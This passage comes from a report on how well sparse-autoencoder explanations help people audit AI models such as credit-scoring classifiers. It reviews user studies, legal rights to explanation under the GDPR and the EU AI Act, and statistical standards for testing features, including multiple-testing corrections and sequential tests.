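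They found the rankings helpful, and some found features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable. But the tool showed only a few words around each active token, so they couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the article had the wrong topic in the dataset. The short extracts also made features hard to test. A feature's activation depends on the rest of the article, so pasting an extract into the tool's test box could give a different result. By default, the tool also shows only the strongest examples. For one feature, these are all about nuclear weapons, while weaker examples are about international conflict more broadly.

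Some controls confused participants, including those for ranking features by error rate. Some features had no clear meaning, and one participant thought the poor quality of the SAEs would limit the tool. The tool didn't show every feature that was active on one text, which most participants wanted and a bank would need to explain a single refusal.

The average usability score was 79 out of 100, which counts as "good" on a standard scale, but this measures how much participants liked the interface. The study had no comparison group and did not score whether participants' conclusions about the classifier were right. Five people are enough to find common faults in an interface, since a problem that affects a third of users will affect at least one of the five about 87% of the time, but they are too few to show that SAE features help people understand a model. Kerrigan and colleagues call the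 study a pilot and note that their rankings show what correlates with a prediction, not what causes it.

### Twelve students and a search tool

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a concept instead of a mistake. The user types in the concept, and the tool suggests which layer's SAE to use and which features match. The user can then test a feature on new text or steer the model with it.

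Twelve computer science students tried the tool. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs. Each spent 20 minutes on training, 20 on finding the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", 20 on a concept of their choice, and 20 on a questionnaire and interview. They gave the tool's six components average ratings between 4.42 and 4.58 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ease of learning got the lowest average of any question, 4.33.

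All twelve students did the "negative emotions" task, but the paper reports no success rate for it, and no other group did the same task with a different tool, such as Neuronpedia. The results therefore don't show how well people find features. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people new to SAEs might have difficulties that these students did not.

In a separate demonstration, an expert user found that a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics" also responded strongly to a text in which "plant" meant a factory. The example stood out on the tool's plot of how strongly each text activates the feature against how well the text fits the label. An auditor could catch a misleading label in the same way, but one demonstration doesn't show how often ordinary users would.

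### Predicting when a feature is active

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) gave people a task with right and wrong answers. They chose two features of an SAE for an image model, one for tree branches and one for water, and divided photos of birds into 16 squares each. Participants saw five photos with a feature's activity marked as low, medium or high on every square, and described what the feature responded to. They then predicted its activity in each square of ten more photos, five that activated the feature strongly and five chosen at random.

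A language model did the same task using captions of the squares. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, where 1 is perfect.

| Feature | Language model | People, average | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Most people described both features correctly but found it harder to predict the features' activity. People can't infer from a correct label such as "water" how strongly the feature will respond to a calm lake or to small ripples.

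The human averages are probably too high. The team dropped five of the 21 people who began the study because their descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "an object part". An audit would need to count people who can't make sense of a feature. The two features were also unusually easy. Across 200 features from the same SAE, the language model's average score was only 0.35, although those features were scored on a finer activity scale.

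Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the automated score captures how good people find an explanation. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.62 between human and automated scores over 14 photos, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be weak or strong. Because the language model outperformed the average person on both features, a high automated score may overstate what a human reader would understand.

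The feature was inactive everywhere on six other photos. Seven of the 16 people recognised this more reliably than the language model did, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the other nine.

### Predicting an image classifier's decisions

Colin and colleagues tested whether people could learn to predict an image classifier's decisions. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks with eight conditions each, or about 48 people per group if split evenly. Participants saw images with the classifier's decisions and an explanation, then predicted its decisions on new images. One group got no explanation, and a control group got uninformative maps to test whether any coloured map would help. According to Fel, each of the three sessions had five training images and seven test images.

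The paper that introduced CRAFT, the method that finds concepts by factorising activations, reused this test (*CRAFT* (2022) also tested ACE, which groups similar image segments). It measures

utility = average accuracy with the explanation / average accuracy without one

In a task with huskies and wolves, where the classifier had a bias to discover, people with CRAFT predicted 94.5% of decisions correctly and people without an explanation 61.6%, which gives a utility of 1.53. The second task used leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and the third used two species of fox that the classifier confused in complex ways. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

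| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Uninformative map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient map | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| Grad-CAM, a heatmap method based on a late layer | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

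CRAFT was clearly the most useful method for huskies and wolves. For leaves, it was barely better than a gradient map. For foxes, no method gave a meaningful gain, and people who saw ACE's concepts scored 13 points lower than people who saw no explanation. *CRAFT* concludes only that no method beat the baseline, but a gap this large suggests that concepts can mislead people on hard cases.

The results give some reason to think SAE features could help people predict a model's behavior, because CRAFT, like an SAE, explains activations with a learned dictionary. But people using CRAFT saw only a few top-ranked concepts for one class, and none of the three SAE studies used this test.

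A concept can also make sense to people without helping them predict anything. In another CRAFT experiment, participants saw five image crops and picked the one from a different concept. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and the 37 people without a computing background were right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that the crops for one concept look alike, but not that the classifier relies on what they share.

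### Prediction tests for text

Researchers could run similar tests on SAE explanations of text models. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used 20 articles from the news dataset in the SAEfarer study. Participants classified each article without help, then saw a concept explanation and predicted the model's answer. They separately rated how understandable, plausible and helpful the explanation was, so researchers can compare these ratings with how accurately participants predicted the model's answers.

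The study's prediction scores are hard to interpret because the models were 80 to 90% accurate on the articles it used. A participant who ignored the explanation and gave the correct topic would match the model at least 80% of the time. A better study would include more of the model's mistakes, to test whether people have learned how the model differs from a careful reader.

*ConSim* (2025) reduces the need for participants by using a language model in their place. The language model sees a classifier's decisions with concept explanations, then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts. This makes it easier to compare many explanation methods, but the vision study is a reason to check the results with people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested language models' explanations of their own answers with 28 volunteers. All were students, and 18 used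 language models frequently. Loan applicants would on average have much less experience with these models.

### Better decisions and reliance on wrong outputs

An explanation can improve decisions overall while making people worse at catching the model's mistakes. Suppose the bank's model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and loan officers can accept or reverse each decision:

| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions reversed | Correct final decisions |
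|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 66 |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 |

The bank would get ten more correct decisions, but the officers would let 16 mistakes through instead of 10, because the explanations would make them more willing to accept any decision the model made. Researchers can measure this over-reliance only with cases in which they know the model is wrong. The three SAE studies can't show whether SAE labels cause it, because their participants were never asked to accept or reject a model's decision.

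*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) reports a study of 42 people whose jobs involve making decisions, in fields such as marketing and operations. Participants predicted bike rentals and studied graphs of how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Some could question a chatbot about the graphs, while others had a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers had trained the model on reduced data and included some cases where this made it predict badly, so participants had a reason not to always follow it. Both groups saw the graphs, so comparing them tests the kind of help people get with explanations, not the effect of having explanations.

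*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) uses a design that can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. Participants made decisions about when to claim social security. One group received no explanations, another received "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but give no useful information, and a third received explanations they could act on. An SAE study could do the same by giving one group the real feature labels and another labels from randomly chosen features. If both groups trusted the model equally, the labels' content would not be the reason for their trust.

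### Who has taken part

| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerrigan and colleagues | 5 PhD students who knew about SAEs | None | Liking |
| Li and colleagues | 12 computer science students who knew about SAEs | None | Liking |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | 21 people, 16 of them kept | A language model, but no other group of people | Predicting a feature's activity |
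| Colin and colleagues | 1,150 people online | No explanation, and uninformative maps | Predicting the model from attribution maps |

We found no studies of SAE explanations with regulators, professional auditors or people affected by a decision. In medicine, where a doctor might act on an explanation, researchers have relied on automated checks. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) used statistical measures to judge features for chest X-rays and an AI model to name them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) also used an AI model to describe features, and all three of its interpretability tests can run without a doctor.

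Results from students who already know about SAEs may not carry over to auditors or refused applicants. An auditor has to decide whether a feature's label is good enough to support a finding. A refused applicant may never have heard of an SAE, and might take the label "applicant's nationality" as proof of discrimination when it is a bad description of a feature that responds to several different things.

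Testing whether SAE labels improve decisions would also take far more people than these SAE studies recruited. Suppose officers without explanations reverse half of the model's mistakes, and the bank wants to know whether labels raise that share to 70%. If each officer judged one mistaken decision, the study would need about 93 officers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Giving each officer several cases would reduce that number, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

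## Legal duties and the evidence an explanation should carry

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, people can already ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. An applicant refused credit this way can therefore demand an explanation.

### The Austrian credit case

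In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The company told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that the information she received was wrong, because it included a score that suggested very good credit standing.

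The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the customer has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" comes close to legally requiring that the explanation be faithful. If the real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" account, the company has to explain the difference.

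An expert in the Vienna proceedings wanted the company to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company must explain its model even if the model is complicated.

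The Court added that it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. The bank in the lending example could do this with black-box access by changing the debts in the application, running the model again, and telling the applicant that the model would have approved her with debts of £6,000 instead of £9,000. A list of SHAP scores would be a poor substitute, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores can't guarantee the right answer about such a change.

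Companies can't avoid the duty simply by claiming that the explanation contains trade secrets. They must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases.

In August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a draft law that would amend the GDPR, according to the lawyer Kowalski (2026) in *AI Act*.

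### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, which doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies when a business bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

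The Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so in lending it will probably matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the model's help. Kowalski reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't stop a system from counting as high-risk. BEUC, the European consumer federation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

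Article 13 of the Act concerns an earlier stage, when a developer supplies a system to a business. Its original 2024 wording requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the business to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain its output.

The two articles have different start dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 13. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 for lending and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that updates an older model must therefore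 decide whether the update is a significant change.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether an applicant could rely on Article 86 before then.

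The 2026 amendment also adds Article 4a, which allows companies to process sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but only when synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. A bank would not need this permission to test invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If it trained a probe on real applicants' ethnic origin, it would have to show why invented data weren't enough. It would also have to keep the sensitive data from other parties, so an outside auditor might have to supply the method and let the bank run it.

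### US credit rules and technical standards

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants who are refused credit a right to the specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons. A lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. It accepts several ways of selecting those reasons, including finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. These averages are baselines like those that attribution methods need, and the two can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The commentary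 also notes that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so a list of the 50 features active on one token would be too long to send to an applicant.

Technical standards are less specific about credit but broader in scope. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out four properties:

- Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs.
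- Meaningful: the intended recipient can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

NIST treats "meaningful" and "explanation accuracy" as separate principles, much as researchers distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Both the NIST principles and ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification on methods for explaining AI systems, are voluntary.

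### Whether a list of features would be enough

None of these provisions explicitly requires evidence from a model's activations. A lender can meet much of its duty to an applicant by changing the application and rerunning the model, if it tests enough changes to find the ones that matter.

A list of SAE features would probably not satisfy the Court of Justice of the European Union on its own. Suppose a bank sends an applicant "late repayment, 2.2; formal correspondence, 1.4; household spending, 0.9". She can't tell which facts in her file produced these numbers, whether they raised or lowered her score, or what she could change. If the label on the first feature is wrong, the bank has also given her a false account of the decision, as Dun & Bradstreet Austria may have done.

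An authority investigating the model's decisions could still use features as leads to test with matched applications. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company that uses personal data and from others that process the data on its behalf. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also go through the authority that supervises the system to obtain documentation that companies keep under the AI Act. An SAE report written for engineers could therefore become evidence in a discrimination case.

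### A graded standard of evidence

The requirements in the following table are this report's synthesis of the experiments in the earlier sections, and no law or technical standard sets them. They are stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

| Claim | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal hypothesis | "This feature may represent nationality" | A label tested for false alarms and misses |
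| Use | "Nationality lowers the score" | An intervention, a matched control, and agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds |
| Absence | "The model doesn't use nationality" | A detection rate measured on planted cases |
| Statement to an affected person | "We refused you because of missed payments" | The evidence for the underlying claim, plus a comprehension test |

The two label errors need separate tests. The auditor measures false alarms by collecting passages that don't fit the label, including some that almost fit, and counting how many activate the feature. If none of 299 passages does, she can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate on text of that kind is below 1%. She measures misses by collecting passages that fit the label, chosen without looking at the feature's activity. If the feature is inactive on 50 of 200 such passages, it misses about a quarter of such text.

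To test whether a model uses a concept, an auditor can ablate the concept's feature, but she must compare the result with ablations of control features that are active about as often and change the activations by about as much. If the control ablations were much smaller, she could mistake the effect of size for the effect of the concept. Ablations can differ widely in size. In the example from Guo and colleagues about the language spoken in Turkey, ablating the top-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd, yet barely affected the answer.

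She also needs to change the stated nationality in the application itself. In the earlier two-number example, ablation and steering both seemed to confirm a false accusation, and only comparing matched applications showed that it was false. If she suspects a proxy, such as the applicant's university, she should change that instead.

The auditor should check whether SAEs trained with different seeds support the same conclusion, not whether they share a particular feature, because another SAE may spread the same information over several features. She can repeat the whole search with each SAE and check whether the features she finds have similar effects on the score. If only one SAE in five supports the accusation, she should report it as a hypothesis.

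To support a claim that a behaviour is absent, the auditor plants it in copies of the model and runs exactly the same search on them. Finding it in all of 20 copies would give 95% confidence that the search detects at least 86% of such cases. A clean result is more reassuring when the detection rate is higher. If there was a 20% chance beforehand that the model penalises nationality, and the search never gives false alarms, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9.1% when the search detects 60% of cases and to 2.4% when it detects 90%. Planted penalties may be larger than real ones, so the report should state the smallest penalty for which the auditor measured the detection rate.

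To test whether applicants would understand the notice, the bank should have people like them read it and answer questions about it, such as which facts led to the refusal, whether paying off the card would have changed the result, and whether the notice means that the bank considered nationality. The bank should write the correct answers in advance and count how many readers draw a false conclusion. Good results don't show that the notice is accurate, because readers might understand a false reason perfectly.

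Any report that relies on an SAE should also include the reconstruction error, both as a share of the activation and as a change in the model's output. Both are needed because a small share of the activation can account for a much larger share of the score, as in the two-number example. The report should also include the result of a simpler method on the same question, such as a probe, a direct question to the model or matched applications. If matched applications had already shown the penalty, the reader should know that the SAE explained a known problem rather than discovering it.

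A simpler method can also put an upper limit on how often an effect occurs when the auditor finds no sign of it. If she tests 1,500 randomly chosen applications and changing the nationality never reverses the decision, she can be 95% confident that the change would reverse fewer than 0.2% of decisions on similar applications. This limit covers only reversals, so she should also report changes in the score. It doesn't cover applications unlike those she sampled.

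### Testing 65,536 features at once

These requirements apply once the auditor has a feature to test. She usually finds it by searching a large dictionary, which will produce many false leads unless she corrects for the number of features she tests.

Suppose an SAE has 65,536 features and none of them has any real association with refusal. The auditor tests each one at the 5% level, meaning that a feature with no association has a 5% chance of passing. She should expect

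65,536 × 0.05 ≈ 3,277

false positives. Someone who reads the labels of 3,277 features will almost certainly find a few that suggest discrimination.

The expected number of false positives is 3,277 whether or not the features are independent. If they are independent, the actual number will usually fall within about 110 of that. But features that split one concept tend to be active together, so they also tend to pass or fail together, and the number in any one audit might be far higher or lower than expected.

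The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each feature must then have a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real association) below 0.05 / 65,536, or about 0.00000076. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, no matter how the features are related, but it misses many real associations, especially for concepts that appear in few applications.

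The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the features reported. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × 0.05 / m

She then reports the first k features. Suppose there are only five features, with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.60. Without a correction, the first four pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.01, so only the first passes.

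With 65,536 features, the procedure would list 100 only if the hundredth-smallest p-value were at most 0.000076, and it would keep the expected share of false positives in the list to at most 5%. This guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. A version that allows any dependence would make the p-value limits about 12 times stricter here.

The auditor can also account for the dependence by using the data. She shuffles the decisions among the applications, which breaks any real link with the features, and records the strongest association in the dictionary. After repeating this 1,000 times, she accepts only features whose real association is stronger than 95% of those maximums. Shuffling preserves the relationships between features, so ten versions of the missed-payments feature don't count as ten independent tests. However, if refusal rates differ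 between branches or years, she should shuffle only within each branch or year.

She can also divide the applications into two sets, use one to choose 20 candidates and test those on the other. The Bonferroni limit is then 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. She must not look at the second set until she has fixed the candidates, their labels and the test. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to measure the effects of interventions.

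They also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when selecting features, and the top-ranked feature in the Turkish example passed it but still had almost no effect. Such a correction makes it less likely that an association arose by chance, but it doesn't make the association evidence that the model uses the feature.

Choosing among measures creates the same problem as choosing among features. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs, their rankings on the benchmark's measures were almost independent, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. If ten measures were independent, any given SAE of the four would have a 94% chance of coming first on at least one. A developer who picks the measure after seeing the results can therefore nearly always claim to have the best SAE. The audit plan should name the measures in advance, and the report should include the results for all of them.

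### Checking results as they arrive

Ablations take time, so an auditor may want to check the results after each batch and stop when they seem convincing. With an ordinary significance test, this makes false positives more likely. If she tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

A sequential test lets her check the results as often as she likes. Suppose that, on each application, she ablates the chosen feature and a newly drawn matched control, and counts a win if ablating the chosen feature lowers the refusal score more. She hopes to reject the hypothesis that the chosen feature wins half the time. She starts with an evidence value of 1, then multiplies it by 1.6 after each win and by 0.4 after each loss.

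If the feature really wins half the time, the average multiplier is (1.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 1, so the evidence value does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how many times she checks. She can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and keep the error rate to at most 5%. Seven wins in a row would be enough to reach 20, since 1.6⁷ is about 26.8. A feature that wins 80% of the time would need about 17 applications on average.

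The multipliers must be fixed before the test, and the order of the applications must not depend on the results. If she tests every feature in the dictionary this way, a Bonferroni correction raises the required value from 20 to 65,536 × 20, or about 1.3 million. Because each win multiplies the evidence, 30 straight wins would reach that value. A feature that wins 80% of the time would need about 75 applications.

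The auditor can also use a counterpart to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the features by evidence value and finds the largest k for which the kth largest value is at least m / (0.05 × k). For a list of 100 features, the hundredth value would have to be at least 13,107. The procedure keeps the expected share of false positives to at most 5% however the features depend on each other, which suits SAE dictionaries.

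### Rare cases and false alarms

A feature that passes every test may still make a poor alarm. Suppose the bank uses one to detect applications that the model has misread. The feature catches 90% of misread applications and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. If the model misreads one application in 1,000, then in 100,000 applications:

- 100 are misread, and the feature catches 90 of them.
- 99,900 are not misread, and the feature flags 999 of them.

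Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are right, or about 8%. In general,

share of alerts that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the share of cases that are real.

A standard label test can hide this problem because it usually contains a much higher share of positive examples than ordinary use. If half the test passages were misread applications, 99% of the same feature's alerts would be right. The bank therefore needs to estimate what share of the applications it receives are misread, which it can do by having people check a random sample.

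For half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 test passages with no false alarms. Adding a second check may be easier. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would confirm 81 real cases and about 10 false ones, so 89% of the confirmed alerts would be right. A loan officer who reads the application without seeing the feature's label would be a better second check than another feature from the same SAE, whose mistakes are unlikely to be independent.
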